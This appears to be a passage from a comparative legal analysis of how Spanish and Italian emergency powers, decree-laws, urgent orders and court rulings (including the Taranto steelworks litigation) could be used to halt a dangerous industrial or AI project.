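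The cabinet can probably let officials apply a criterion set out in the decree itself. Article 10 also required the authorities to suspend any establishment whose way of operating might spread the virus, and the court left that clause in force. A decree could therefore order a halt at every site running a particular AI model and leave officials to find the sites. Ordering a halt at every site the minister considers dangerous would be riskier, because the minister would then be making the decision that belongs in the decree.

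The legal instrument used to stop a project also determines which court reviews the decision. A decree declaring a state of alarm has the rank of a statute, so only the Constitutional Court can review it, while the ordinary courts review the ministerial orders that apply it.

### From the 2020 curfew to the 2024 overruling

The court softened its severity test within months. In October 2020 the government had declared another national state of alarm, with a curfew from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m. and limits on entering and leaving each region. Vox challenged that decree too. In the Tribunal Constitucional's *Sentencia 183/2021, de 27 de octubre de 2021* (2021), the majority accepted that people could go out during curfew hours only for permitted purposes, but found that the curfew did not suspend freedom of movement because it lasted at most seven hours and fell at night. It also held that the curfew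 and the regional border closures were proportionate.

Balaguer Callejón (2021), who had dissented in July, objected in a separate opinion that the new reasoning contradicted judgment 148/2021. The objection seems right, because for seven hours a day people were under almost the same rule that the court had called a suspension three months earlier.

The court remained strict about parliamentary control. It annulled the single six-month extension of the state of alarm that Congress had authorised, and the general delegation of powers to the regional presidents. A government that wanted to keep a project closed for long under a state of alarm should therefore return to Congress regularly, even though the Organic Law sets no maximum length for an extension.

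The court stopped using the severity test in 2023. It upheld judges' decisions to have children and people without legal capacity vaccinated against their guardians' wishes, and it upheld pandemic bans on demonstrations. In the vaccination cases it asked whether the measure had a precise basis in statute and was proportionate. In the first demonstration case, three judges objected that their colleagues were overruling judgment 148/2021 without admitting it.

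On 5 November 2024 the court, with Conde-Pumpido by then its president, expressly abandoned the 2021 doctrine in a case about a health law in the region of Galicia. The law listed measures that regional officials could take against an epidemic, including quarantine, restrictions on movement and compulsory vaccination. Vox argued, among other things, that these were really suspensions of rights. The majority rejected that argument in the Tribunal Constitucional's *STC 136/2024, de 5 de noviembre de 2024* (2024).

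Under the new doctrine, suspending a fundamental right is a formal act that requires a state of exception or siege. Suspension is subject to a strict time limit, closer political control and a judicial check that the situation is exceptional. A right can be limited very severely without being suspended, but the limitation needs a proper legal basis and must be proportionate.

The court also redefined the purpose of a state of alarm. A state of alarm exempts the government from two formal requirements: a parliamentary statute for each restriction, and the division of powers between the state and the regions. It does not allow more severe restrictions than ordinary law does. The government can use it when a crisis is too urgent for legislation, or when the state has to take over powers that normally belong to the regions.

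Garrido López thinks this saved the state of alarm from being nearly useless. In June 2021 the Supreme Court had accepted that ordinary health law could support even general restrictions on movement if they were sufficiently justified. A month later the Constitutional Court reserved the most severe restrictions for a state of exception, so very few measures were left that required a state of alarm but not a state of exception.

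### Business closures under ordinary law

The Constitutional Court still annulled Galicia's entire list of measures, because they restricted rights in the most strongly protected part of the Constitution, such as bodily integrity and freedom of movement. Such restrictions require an organic law, which needs an absolute majority in Congress, so a regional parliament cannot pass one. The Tribunal Constitucional (2024) relied on this ruling soon afterwards, in judgment 141/2024, when it annulled similar health powers that a region had created by decree-law.

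The Tribunal Constitucional used the history of Spanish health legislation to explain why business closures do not need an organic law. In November 1985 Congress took three articles out of a general health bill because they restricted the most protected rights, and passed them separately as an organic law. The powers to seize products, suspend activities and close companies stayed in the ordinary statute because they affected only property and freedom of enterprise. An ordinary public health statute of 2011 also allows the preventive closure of industrial premises.

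Parliament could therefore pass an ordinary statute, which needs only a simple majority, to authorise officials to halt dangerous computing. The statute would have to define precisely enough when officials may act and what they may order. It also could not affect the most protected rights, and a company developing AI would probably argue that it did. Those rights include scientific and technical creation, so if a court accepted that training a model falls under that right, the statute would have to be an organic law.

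### The dispute over a formal test

Five of the twelve judges agreed that the Galician measures were void but objected to overruling judgment 148/2021. In a separate opinion, they argued that the case did not require it, because a regional law could not authorise such measures however they were classified. They accused the majority of inventing a complaint to discard a precedent it disliked. Garrido López replies that the complaint was real. The court's summary of Vox's arguments supports him, because the party's deputies had described the measures as a genuine suspension of liberties.

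The five judges also said that the overruling was not the reason for the decision, so a future majority might treat the 2024 doctrine as a remark that does not bind it. The court has already changed its doctrine once, overruling Judgment 148/2021 after a little over three years, when its membership had changed. The 2024 doctrine stands for now, and Garrido López still described it as the court's position in 2026. Lawyers will keep seeing the older judgment cited, as in the arguments that the Tribunal Constitucional (2025) summarised in a later public health case, and need to check whether a text that cites it was written before November 2024.

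On the substance, the five judges think a court should first decide what a measure really is and then apply the safeguards that go with it. Under the formal test, the government's choice of procedure determines which safeguards apply. Garrido López reads this as a warning that a government could avoid Congress's prior approval simply by not declaring a suspension. The five do not put it in those terms, but the majority did in 2021.

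Vicente Álvarez García, whose 2025 article Garrido López discusses, calls the new doctrine an extreme risk to democracy. He argues that a prime minister who wanted drastic powers would no longer need a state of emergency, because an organic law could severely restrict every fundamental right. The only limit would be proportionality, and a court whose membership depends on political majorities would have the final say on that. Such a law might even permit harsher measures than a state of siege.

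Garrido López answers that the old test would not have stopped that prime minister either. A compliant court could have found that the measure was not severe enough to count as a suspension. He concedes that the same restriction may now be a limitation or a suspension depending on which state the government declares. But he thinks people are better protected against a limitation, because their right remains in force and they can ask a court whether the measure is proportionate.

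His first point is convincing, but the second overlooks timing. Congress votes on a state of exception before it begins, whereas the court ruled on the confinement 16 months after it started and more than a year after it ended. Even thorough judicial review can come too late to help the people who had to stay at home.

A company has less at stake in this dispute than a citizen does, because the court did not use the severity test to protect businesses even in 2021. But a company can no longer argue that a total shutdown is so severe that the government should have asked Congress for a state of exception first.

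### Halting one industry after 2024

The government therefore no longer has to move from a state of alarm to a state of exception because a measure is severe. If the other conditions are met, a state of alarm can be the legal basis for completely halting one industry, as can an ordinary statute that covers the danger.

The 2024 judgment does not appear to be limited to public health. The Tribunal Constitucional stated its conclusion for alarm decrees in general, and its definition of suspension does not depend on the type of danger. The company might argue for a narrower reading because the court relied heavily on Article 43 of the Constitution, which requires the authorities to protect public health, and took all its examples from the pandemic, but this argument looks weak.

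The company has a better argument about the legal basis. The Organic Law still determines which measures the government can take under a state of alarm, and in 2021 the Tribunal Constitucional said that the government must stay within the law even when a measure is necessary. The 2024 judgment did not change that. Outside a health crisis, the government therefore probably has to rely on Article 11(c). None of these judgments settles whether the power to occupy premises includes the power to leave them idle.

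The government must also show that the conditions for a state of alarm exist. In 2021 the court said it would be an abuse of power to declare one unless there were extraordinary circumstances that ordinary powers could not handle. The court gives the government and Congress wide but not unlimited discretion in judging whether such circumstances exist. Because Vox had not disputed that the pandemic qualified, judgment 148/2021 offers little guidance for doubtful cases, such as halting a project based on a forecast of what a technology might do.

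A state of exception has probably become harder to justify. The court's 2021 remark that effects matter more than causes would have helped a government wanting to declare one after a technological disaster. But in 2024 the court required an extremely strict definition of the situations that allow rights to be suspended, which is difficult to reconcile with that remark. Unless public order had broken down, a government facing such a disaster would now be safer declaring a state of alarm.

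## Italy: stopping production by decree-law or urgent order

In February 2020, the Italian government issued a decree-law that created a legal basis for closing businesses, and a month later it halted most of the country's industry. Ministers, prefects and mayors can also issue urgent orders without new legislation, but the best-known attempt to close a factory that way failed in court.

Parliament has never used Article 78 of the Constitution, which covers war. In *Covid-19 Country Report*, Civitarese Matteucci, Pioggia and colleagues (2022) doubt that even this article permits a true state of exception, because parliament can limit the powers it gives the government.

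### From the cabinet to conversion

A decree-law under Article 77 goes through five steps:

1. The cabinet adopts the decree. Under Article 15 of Law 400 of 1988, the preamble must give the reasons for its necessity and urgency, and the measures must be specific, apply immediately and match the decree's title.
2. The President of the Republic signs it. Presidents seldom refuse, but Giorgio Napolitano did in 2009, when the cabinet wanted to stop doctors from ending the artificial feeding of one patient, Eluana Englaro, after a final court judgment had allowed it.
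3. The official gazette publishes the decree, which then binds a firm as a statute would.
4. The government presents it to parliament on the same day. Even if parliament has been dissolved, both houses must meet within five days.
5. The two houses convert the decree into law by passing an identical text within sixty days. They can amend it as they like.

If parliament misses the deadline for converting the decree-law into statute, the decree-law lapses retroactively. This also undermines any DPCM (a decree of the Prime Minister) issued under it, because a DPCM is only an administrative act and needs a basis in statute. Marazzita records the jurist Federico Sorrentino's view that such an act does not lapse automatically and that someone must have it annulled in the ordinary way. A company that has shut down its machines would therefore be wise to challenge the DPCM in court while parliament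 is still debating the decree-law.

The government cannot prolong a halt by reissuing the same decree every sixty days unless new grounds of necessity and urgency have arisen. Governments used to reissue decrees without such grounds, sometimes for years, until the Constitutional Court prohibited the practice in 1996.

Parliament can change a decree considerably. According to Civitarese Matteucci and colleagues, it converted 15 decree-laws into law between 23 February and 17 July 2020, with 860 amendments. One of them grew by about 40,000 words. But because time is short, usually only the first house makes changes and the second approves the result. A company that wants an exemption therefore usually has to get it into the text in the first house.

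### What the Constitutional Court will not accept

Italian governments use decree-laws routinely. According to Civitarese Matteucci and colleagues, four successive cabinets issued an average of two a month between 2008 and 2016 and treated necessity and urgency as a matter of political discretion.

Jurists disagree about whether conversion cures a decree-law that was never urgent. Under the dominant view, which Marazzita shares, the conversion law replaces the decree, and nobody can then challenge the decree for lack of urgency. Carlo Esposito argued that the Constitution regulates decree-laws without giving the government any right to issue them. On his theory, the conversion law is also defective if there was no emergency.

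The Constitutional Court's case law is closer to Esposito's result. The Court annuls a provision even after conversion if necessity and urgency were evidently missing. It did so in 2007 and 2008 and then, as Acierno points out, not again for sixteen years, until judgment 146/2024. The provision annulled in 2024 removed opera-house directors from office early once they had turned 70, but the title of the decree containing it referred to public bodies, legislative deadlines and social solidarity. In *Una sentenza necessaria*, Fabrizzi (2024) expects the judgment to be a point of no return in the long dispute over the abuse of decree-laws.

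The opera-house provision failed because nothing about it was urgent. A cabinet that halts a dangerous project may need only enough evidence to make a plausible case for urgency, such as a written warning from outside evaluators and the date training will finish.

The Constitutional Court also requires a decree-law to have homogeneous content, and parliament may not add unrelated matter when converting it. In 2014 the Court annulled drug rules that parliament had inserted into a decree on the Turin Winter Olympics. The Court's report on its work in 2025 covers this limit under a separate heading. A government should therefore order a halt in a separate decree, not in a package on energy or public administration.

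The Court has not yet ruled on the urgency of the most disputed recent decree, the security decree of April 2025. According to *Rovesciare la Costituzione performativa* (2025), that decree created 11 new crimes and 11 new aggravating circumstances, and its preamble lacked the specific reasons that Law 400 requires. One challenge, brought as a dispute between constitutional bodies, contested the cabinet's decision to adopt the decree. The Court found this challenge inadmissible (Corte costituzionale, *Decisioni dicembre 2025*, 2025), so it did not examine whether there had been an emergency.

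### The shutdown of March 2020

Italy confirmed its first two COVID-19 cases on 30 January 2020. The next day the cabinet declared a six-month national state of emergency under the Civil Protection Code of 2018. The declaration allowed the civil-protection authorities to issue orders, which they used mainly to speed up purchases for the health service, but it did not itself close any businesses.

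The power to close businesses came from Decree-Law 6/2020 of 23 February. Article 1 required the authorities to contain the virus in areas with an infection of unknown origin, and listed examples of measures they could take. Article 2 let them take "further" measures elsewhere. The Prime Minister was to adopt the measures by decree (DPCM), on the health minister's proposal and after consulting other ministers and the regions. Parliament converted the decree-law into law on 5 March, eleven days after it was issued.

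A DPCM of 11 March closed most shops. On the evening of Sunday 22 March the Prime Minister signed another, which suspended all industrial and commercial production in Italy from the next day, except for activities listed in an annex. UNEP's *Decree of the President of the Council of Ministers 22 March 2020* (2020), a summary in the UN environment programme's legal database, and a law firm's note, Latham & Watkins' *Italian Government Suspends Non-Essential Industrial and Commercial Production Activities* (2020), set out the exceptions:

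- Food production, utilities, essential public services and the other activities in the annex could continue, as could the production and delivery of medicines and medical devices and anything else that helped to deal with the emergency.
- Firms that supplied a permitted industry could continue after notifying the prefect, who represents the central government in each province.
- Plants with a continuous production cycle could also continue after notifying the prefect, if stopping them would seriously damage the plant or risk an accident.
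- Aerospace, defence and other strategic firms outside the annex needed the prefect's authorisation.
- Any suspended business could carry on through remote work.

A supplier that had notified the prefect could keep working until the prefect decided that the permitted industry did not need it and suspended it, whereas a firm that needed authorisation had to stay closed until the prefect agreed. For a dangerous project, a government would want to require authorisation, because the project would then stay closed while an overworked prefect's office reached a decision.

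Suspended firms had three days, until Wednesday 25 March, to wind down, which included shipping goods in stock. A week later, Spain gave firms only one day to shut down processes that they could not stop immediately. A data centre would need much less time.

The economic development minister could change the annex after consulting the economy minister, and did so within three days. No Italian court struck down this power, although Spain's Constitutional Court later struck down a similar power to widen closures. The DPCM was due to expire on 3 April. The government extended and then replaced it, and most manufacturing restarted on 4 May.

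None of these measures would have stopped a company from training an AI model. The annex included information and communication services, and the company could have run the computation remotely anyway. As in Spain, the government wanted to keep people apart, so it had no reason to shut down machines that ran without staff on site.

### Whether the first decree was a blank cheque

Critics called Decree-Law 6/2020 a blank cheque. The measures it listed were only examples, and Article 2 did not define the "further" measures. Article 1 required measures in infected areas to be adequate and proportionate, but Article 2 did not repeat this requirement, and neither article limited how long a prime ministerial decree (DPCM) could last. Disobeying the measures was a minor criminal offence.

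The Constitutional Court had set the relevant standard in judgment 115/2011, on mayors' orders. As *The Role of COVID-19 Soft Law Measures in Italy* (Aperio Bella, Lauri and Capra, 2021) summarises it, a statute can give powers to administrative authorities but must contain the basic political decisions about individual rights and give the authorities sufficient guidance. Article 2 looks defective by that standard, and the national halt to production depended on Article 2 wherever the conditions of Article 1 were not met.

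The government repaired the legal basis two days after the shutdown began. Decree-Law 19/2020 of 25 March repealed nearly all of the first decree and replaced its examples of permitted measures with an exhaustive list, which included suspending business activities. Each measure could last up to 30 days at a time, later 50, and had to be proportionate to the actual risk in the area concerned. The scheme was to end on 31 July, but further decree-laws extended it. The new decree also kept existing closures in force, so the halt of 22 March continued on a firmer legal basis without a new order.

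The Prime Minister or a delegated minister had to report to parliament every fifteen days. When parliament converted the decree in May, it also required the government to explain planned measures to both houses beforehand, unless the measures were too urgent for that. Vernata (2021), in *Legalità sostanziale*, calls parliament's reaction "not very rapid".

The scheme came before the Constitutional Court after police fined a man 400 euros for leaving his home in Trevi nel Lazio on 20 April 2020 without a valid reason. The justice of the peace in Frosinone suspected that the two decree-laws had handed legislative power to the Prime Minister, and argued that the Constitution recognises no emergency except war.

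The Corte costituzionale disagreed in *Sentenza 198/2021* (2021). It held that Decree-Law 19/2020 had authorised the Prime Minister only to carry out measures that the decree itself defined. The decree also required the Prime Minister to choose among them in proportion to the risk, normally after hearing a scientific committee. In the Court's view, such a criterion is characteristic of administrative power and incompatible with a transfer of legislative power.

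The Court compared the measures with "necessitated acts", whose content a statute fixes in advance, as opposed to "necessitated orders", whose content the authority chooses to suit the situation. Urgent orders and civil-protection orders are necessitated orders. The government's lawyers had defended the lockdown as an exercise of the civil-protection power, but the Court treated it as a separate scheme that parliament had been free to create.

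The Court found the challenge to the first decree, Decree-Law 6/2020, inadmissible because the DPCM of 22 March had expired six days before the man went out. It therefore never decided whether the government had a sufficient basis for stopping the country's factories on 23 March. It also examined only the division of power between parliament and government, not the separate rules that require a statute for restrictions on particular rights. A company that relied on freedom of enterprise could still invoke those rules.

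Scholars still disagree about the outcome. Lamberti (2022), in *La Corte costituzionale e il salvataggio forzato dei DPCM*, calls the judgment a forced rescue of the DPCMs and criticises the comparison with necessitated acts. According to Sboro (2022), criticism continued even after the exhaustive list of March 2020. Massa (2021), in *A General and Constitutional Outline of Italy's Efforts against COVID-19*, concludes that the measures stayed within the flexibility that the Constitution allows. He concedes that the government marginalised parliament but notes that this problem predates the pandemic, and he sees no need for a new emergency clause.

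Despite its weaknesses, the judgment gives government lawyers a model. The decree-law should name the measure, say when officials may use it and for how long, and require expert advice. A DPCM can then apply the measure to particular sites. The reasoning strongly suggests that a decree allowing "any necessary measure" against dangerous computing would fail, because the Court relied on the absence of such a clause in the second decree.

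The choice of instrument also affects how quickly a company can get to court. A company can challenge a DPCM directly before an administrative court, which can suspend the decree. It cannot take a decree-law to the Constitutional Court on its own and has to persuade a judge in a pending case to refer the question.

### How much the regions can decide

Italy's regions have wide powers over health care. In December 2020, Valle d'Aosta relied on them to pass a law that let its president allow or suspend industrial, commercial, professional and other activities, even where national rules differed. The Constitutional Court suspended the law in January 2021. According to *Il riparto di competenze tra Stato e Regioni al tempo della pandemia*, the court had never suspended a regional law before.

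The Constitutional Court annulled most of Valle d'Aosta's pandemic law in *Sentenza 37/2021* (2021). The Constitution gives the state exclusive power to legislate on "international prophylaxis", the prevention of diseases that spread across borders, and the Court held that this covered the response to the pandemic. Badini's *Conflitto di competenze tra Stato e Regione nella lotta alla pandemia* explains that the regions may share in the administrative work, but only within political decisions that the state has taken. *Ma è davvero tutta profilassi internazionale* (2021) notes that Valle d'Aosta's special autonomy made no difference.

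The government could not rely on Judgment 37/2021 to stop a technology project whose danger is unrelated to disease. It would need another exclusive state power, most plausibly public order and security or the defence of the state. If it treated the danger as a matter of civil protection, the regions would share the legislative power. The safest course for the cabinet is to state in the decree-law that the danger concerns national security, if the facts support that.

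### Orders that need no new legislation

A government can act faster if a statute already lets somebody issue an order. Several Italian statutes do.

| Legal basis | Who signs | What opens the power | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Protection Code, Article 25 | Prime Minister, usually through the head of the Civil Protection Department | A national emergency that the cabinet has declared | Area, period and terms of the declaration; general principles of law; EU law |
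| Law 833/1978, Article 32 | Health minister, regional president or mayor, depending on the area affected | An urgent need in hygiene, public health or animal health | Temporary; may not infringe the core of fundamental rights |
| Local government code of 2000, Article 50 | Mayor, for the local community | A purely local health or hygiene emergency | Temporary and proportionate |
| Local government code of 2000, Article 54 | Mayor, as an officer of the central government | A grave danger to public safety or urban security | Written reasons; general principles of law; advance notice to the prefect |
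| Public security code of 1931, Article 2 | Prefect | Urgency or grave public necessity | Only what public order and security make indispensable; general principles of law |

Civil-protection orders have the widest reach on paper. The cabinet can declare a national emergency when the scale of a natural or human-caused disaster calls for immediate action with extraordinary powers for a limited time. It can also do so when such a disaster is only imminent, and in January 2020 two confirmed cases of COVID-19 were enough. The orders can then depart from any existing law if they name the main rules they set aside and give specific reasons. They are published in the official gazette, and administrative courts can review them.

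A cabinet could plausibly declare such an emergency if an AI company's agents had disabled hospitals in several regions. But Article 25 exists to coordinate relief, which Aperio Bella and colleagues describe as supporting the population and restoring basic services and infrastructure, normally after seeking the agreement of the regions concerned. An order to disconnect machines that kept hospitals from restarting their systems would fit that purpose, but a general ban on training the model would fit it much less well. In 2020 the government used a decree-law to close businesses even though it had already declared an emergency.

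The health minister's power needs no prior declaration and can cover the whole country. It is limited to hygiene and health, so it is much better suited to closing a contaminated food plant than to stopping a data centre.

#### Whether the old public-security powers survive

Article 2 of the 1931 code, which dates from the Fascist period, allows prefects to take any measures indispensable for public order and security in cases of urgency or grave public necessity. The Constitutional Court upheld it in 1956 on the condition that prefects made their orders temporary, gave reasons for them and respected the principles of the legal system. In 1961 the Court struck the article down to the extent that it allowed prefects to ignore those principles, but the rest is still valid law.

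In 1977 the Corte costituzionale also upheld a 1934 provision on prefects' urgent orders. It drew on that judgment in 2021 to distinguish acts from orders.

A harsher part of the 1931 code let the interior minister declare a "state of public danger" and issue orders that overrode statutes. Most scholars consider this power incompatible with the Constitution, whose drafters rejected every proposal for a domestic state of emergency. A prefect closing a site would therefore do better to rely on Article 2 of the code than on a state of public danger.

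Even Article 2 is a last resort, because a more specific power may exist, as it does for computer systems in Decree-Law 105/2019 on national cybersecurity. If a vulnerability in networks or computer systems creates a grave and imminent risk to national security, the Prime Minister can order the full or partial deactivation of equipment or products used in them, for as long as is strictly necessary. This power could cover machines that agents were using to attack the electricity grid, although it seems to be written for faulty equipment inside the networks that need protection. It would be much harder to apply to a training run that had not yet harmed anything.

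### Why the Taranto closure order failed

The former Ilva steelworks in Taranto, southern Italy, had long been a health problem for the city. In August 2019 smoke escaped from one of its chimneys on four days, and in February 2020 people reported gas smells in the city. On 27 February the mayor issued an urgent order under Articles 50 and 54.

The mayor gave the operator, ArcelorMittal, and the owner, Ilva, sixty days to find and remove the faults. If they found the faulty sections but did not repair them, they had to shut those sections down. If they could not find the cause, they had to shut down the whole "hot area" of blast furnaces, coke ovens, sintering plants and steel shops.

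The companies sued, and the administrative court in Lecce suspended the order. In February 2021 the same court upheld it and gave the companies a new sixty-day deadline to shut down. Before the deadline, the Council of State (Consiglio di Stato), Italy's highest administrative court, suspended the ruling because the companies had argued that a sudden stop would cause them grave and irreparable harm. In June the Council annulled the order, which had not stopped any furnaces in the almost sixteen months it had existed.

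Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza N. 04802/2021* (2021) sets out two conditions for an urgent order by a mayor, necessity and urgency. Necessity means that ordinary powers do not exist or cannot deal with the danger in time. Urgency means that the authority cannot postpone action because harm is reasonably foreseeable in the near future. Courts also ask whether the event was extraordinary and unforeseeable and whether the measure is temporary, but the judges treated these points as signs of whether an order is lawful, not as strict requirements.

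The companies argued that environmental law left the mayor no emergency power over a plant with an integrated environmental permit. The judges rejected this argument, reasoning that ordinary remedies cannot cover every danger, so a mayor may in principle issue an urgent order even against a fully licensed factory.

But a statute, the health code of 1934, already dealt with smoke and fumes. It lets the mayor prescribe measures against harmful emissions. If the plant has an integrated permit, the mayor can do so only when the operator has breached it and the competent authority has reported the breach. In October 2019 the mayor had asked the environment ministry whether these conditions were met. The ministry replied that emissions had stayed within the permit, and that the regional environmental agency had wrongly applied an hourly limit when the permit set a daily one. The mayor could not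 use an urgent order to act despite that reply.

The judges also found no proof of necessity or urgency. The order did not show that the emissions were about to recur or that they would make the city's health situation worse. A government plan already required the operator to install new filters on one production line by the end of 2021 and on the other by August 2023, and the order identified no missed deadline. The judges found no evidence of a "further" danger beyond the one ordinarily connected with production, which the permit was meant to manage.

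The mayor's fact-finding was poor as well. None of the reports cited in the order clearly established what had caused the smoke or the smells. The national environmental institute, which supervised the plant, had traced the smoke to management failings and reported that the operator had already dealt with them. The mayor disregarded this without explanation. The institute later told the court in Lecce that the August smoke had been an isolated event.

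The mayor had relied on the precautionary principle to fill these gaps. The Consiglio di Stato answered that precaution requires specific signs of risk, as complete an assessment as possible and a finding that the measure is strictly necessary. A purely hypothetical risk is not enough, and the principle does not by itself give an authority the power to prohibit a project.

The requirement of a "further" danger makes a plant that has harmed a city for decades harder to close urgently than one that has suddenly started to. The judges accepted that Taranto had a health problem linked to its industry, but stressed that they were reviewing one order, not the plant's overall impact. Their reasoning makes sense only if the ordinary permit system works, but the European Court of Human Rights had found in 2019 that Italy had failed to protect the people living there. The Italian judges replied that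 the clean-up measures had since begun.

An AI company would have less protection on this point because it could not argue that a regulator was already managing the danger, unless it held a comparable permit for its model. But the mayor would still need the same level of evidence. In version B of the test case, an evaluator's general warning about powerful models would probably count as hypothetical, but test results showing what this model could do might not.

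## Italy: how the Taranto steelworks was stopped in 2026

The Council of State annulled the mayor of Taranto's urgent order in 2021, and the steelworks stayed open. Its hot area stopped operating in November 2026 because eleven residents had won an injunction in the civil courts of Milan. The government, whose commissioners were running the plant, had opposed the halt. Since 2012, successive governments had used decree-laws to keep steel production going.

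### The seizure of 2012 and the first decree-law

In July 2012 a judge supervising a criminal investigation in Taranto ordered the seizure of several plants in the steelworks' hot area and prohibited their use. The judge relied on expert reports of grave risks to health and the environment, according to *Come si è arrivati allo stop alla produzione dell'ex Ilva* (2026), a history of the case by the fact-checking site Pagella Politica.

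Seizures like this are an ordinary tool of Italian criminal procedure. A judge can order one before trial if free use of the property could prolong or worsen the effects of a suspected crime. The order requires no declaration of emergency or minister's signature.

But the government can respond with a decree-law. On 3 December 2012 Mario Monti's cabinet issued Decree-Law 207/2012, the first of what Italians call the "Save Ilva" decrees. The seizure formally remained in place, but the decree let the company keep making steel for up to 36 months, provided it met the conditions of an environmental permit that the environment ministry had issued in October.

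### How long a seized plant may keep running

Judges in Taranto asked the Constitutional Court whether a government could override a seizure in this way. The Court has since given three main answers, each about a different decree-law.

| Judgment | What the decree-law allowed | Conditions for continuing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85/2013 | Production at Taranto despite the 2012 seizure | A public permit with dated measures, for up to 36 months | Upheld |
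| 58/2018 | Use of a Taranto blast furnace seized after a fatal accident | A safety plan written by the company, for up to 12 months | Struck down |
| 105/2024 | Continued use of any seized plant of national strategic interest | Measures set by the government, with no time limit | Limited to 36 months |

In 2013 the Court held that no fundamental right has absolute priority over the others, because a right that always prevailed, whether to health or to work, would become a "tyrant" over every other constitutional value. Parliament could therefore keep the plant open to save jobs if it also protected the people living nearby. The permit provided that protection, and the authorities had to act if the company broke the permit's conditions.

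The 2018 case began in June 2015, when a worker died after molten iron from blast furnace 2 burned him. Prosecutors had the furnace seized, but within weeks the government issued a decree-law that let the company keep running it while it prepared a safety plan, due within thirty days. The Court found that the legislature had put production first and had required no immediate protection for workers. It also mattered that the company wrote the plan itself, whereas in 2012 a public authority had set the conditions.

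Judgment 105/2024 concerned a waste-water plant serving the petrochemical industry near Syracuse, in Sicily, but it examined a rule from a decree-law of January 2023 that the government had adopted with Taranto in mind. The rule required judges to let a seized strategic plant keep operating if the government had adopted measures to balance production and jobs against safety, health and the environment. The Court accepted this as a temporary solution but objected that the rule could keep a dangerous plant running indefinitely on reduced safeguards. It therefore added a limit of 36 months, within which the operator must bring the plant back into line with the ordinary rules.

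These judgments leave a government considerable room to override a halt, but they require a public authority to set the conditions, protection to begin at once, and the exemption to end. At Taranto the third requirement was the hardest to meet, because governments kept postponing the plant's cleanup deadlines. The preamble to a later decree-law, reproduced on the technical-regulation site Certifico, lists two earlier decree-laws on Ilva or strategic plants from 2015 and two more from 2023. In December 2025 another decree-law let the operator, Acciaierie d'Italia, spend a remaining 108 million euros to keep the works running, according to a dossier by the Senato, the upper house of parliament.

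### What the EU Court required in June 2024

In July 2021, weeks after the mayor's order had failed, the eleven residents, all members of the parents' association Genitori Tarantini, sued in Milan. They used a collective injunction, a civil action in which a court can order a business to stop conduct that harms many people. Claimants do not have to prove that they have already suffered harm, according to Pagella Politica.

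In September 2022 the Milan court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether Italy's special laws for the steelworks were compatible with the EU directive on industrial emissions. The Court of Justice ruled on 25 June 2024 in case C-626/22.

The EU Court made three points:

- Before the authorities grant or renew a permit, they must assess the plant's effects on human health as well as on the environment.
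- They must consider every pollutant that the plant may emit and that science recognises as harmful, including any that they left out of the original permit.
- They may not repeatedly extend the time for carrying out protective measures once they have identified serious and significant dangers to health or the environment. If the activity presents such dangers, its operation must stop until the operator has dealt with them.

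The last point made another "Save Ilva" decree much less useful. Italian courts generally have to set aside a national statute that conflicts with EU law, and they can do so without asking the Constitutional Court. If the cabinet had simply authorised production again by decree, the Milan judges might have set that decree aside.

The EU Court left the Milan court to decide whether the Taranto steelworks was dangerous. The EU Court's ruling applies only to activities covered by the directive, such as steelmaking and oil refining, so it would not help a government that wanted to stop a company from training software.

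### The injunction in 2026

In February 2026, the Milan court ordered the companies to suspend production in the hot area from 24 August. Acciaierie d'Italia operated the plant and Ilva still owned it. Both were in extraordinary administration, an insolvency procedure that puts large firms under state-appointed commissioners.

The court focused on the permit the environment ministry had issued in July 2025, which allowed steel production until 2037 while the operator gradually converted the plant. Some of the permit's health protection measures lacked sufficiently precise deadlines. The companies could avoid the halt by obtaining a revised permit with firm, reasonably short deadlines and committing to meet them.

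The companies appealed. In late July the Milan court of appeal ordered the halt on stricter terms and gave them ninety days to complete it. The main reason was asbestos, which in the judges' view the companies should have removed entirely by August 2023. The companies may resume production only after they have met the court's environmental conditions, and it is no longer enough to commit to meeting them by set dates.

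The starting date of the ninety days is uncertain. Sky TG24's *Ex Ilva Taranto, i giudici confermano il blocco dell'area a caldo* (2026) refers to the broadcaster's 27 July report of the order but gives the deadline as 28 October, which is ninety days after 30 July. The period may have run from the day the companies formally received the order.

The companies then asked the appeal court to suspend its order while they took the case to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court. The appeal court refused in September. It held that in a conflict between the right to run a business and the public's right to health, only health could prevail.

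The appeal court's decision does not necessarily contradict judgment 85/2013, which rejected an absolute priority for any right, because the appeal court described its reasoning as balancing and the facts had changed. In 2013 the Constitutional Court was assessing a new permit whose deadlines still lay ahead. By 2026 the company had missed important deadlines, and the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against Italy a second time, in May 2022, for failing to protect residents.

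The Court of Cassation's United Civil Sections, the enlarged panel that decides its most important cases, were examining the appeals on 20 October (Zazoom, *Ex Ilva via libera definitivo al decreto*, 2026) and dismissed them all on 29 October. *Ex Ilva, la Cassazione conferma lo stop all'area a caldo* (Pace, 2026) reports that, according to the court, the lower court had relied on the evidence as a whole to find serious and significant dangers and had followed the precautionary principle without violating proportionality. The court also noted that a newer EU directive sets even stricter limits for fine dust.

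#### Why the residents succeeded where the mayor had failed

The mayor had needed to prove an urgent danger that ordinary powers could not deal with in time, whereas the residents had to show serious and significant dangers, which can be chronic. Decades of pollution therefore counted against the mayor's claim of urgency, because the permit system was supposed to manage such pollution. In Milan, the residents could use the same history to argue that the permit system had not worked.

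Their evidence was also more specific than the mayor's, since the appeal court could name a substance and the month by which the companies should have removed it. Both sets of judges discussed precaution, and their answers conflict less than their opposite results suggest. The Council of State had said that a hypothetical risk was not enough, and the Court of Cassation did not treat the risk at Taranto as hypothetical.

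The civil route is slow. The residents waited five years and three months from their first application to the final ruling, including almost two years for the reference to the EU Court. An Italian judge can grant interim relief in urgent cases, but a government facing an immediate danger could hardly rely on private claimants to bring the right case in time. The route also depended on existing, detailed rules on industrial pollution. The judges in Milan could assess the plant against a permit and a directive, but a court dealing with a new technology might have neither.

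### The decree-laws of August and October

The government issued two decree-laws after the appeal court's order. The first, on 26 August, dealt with a separate threat to the plant and did not affect the injunction. It let companies in extraordinary administration renew their financial guarantees for waste and landfill every year. Without it, the works risked having to stop for lack of valid guarantees. Petroni (2026), in *Ex Ilva, è legge il decreto sulle garanzie per rifiuti e discariche*, reports that the Chamber of Deputies gave its final approval on 20 October by 125 votes to 43.

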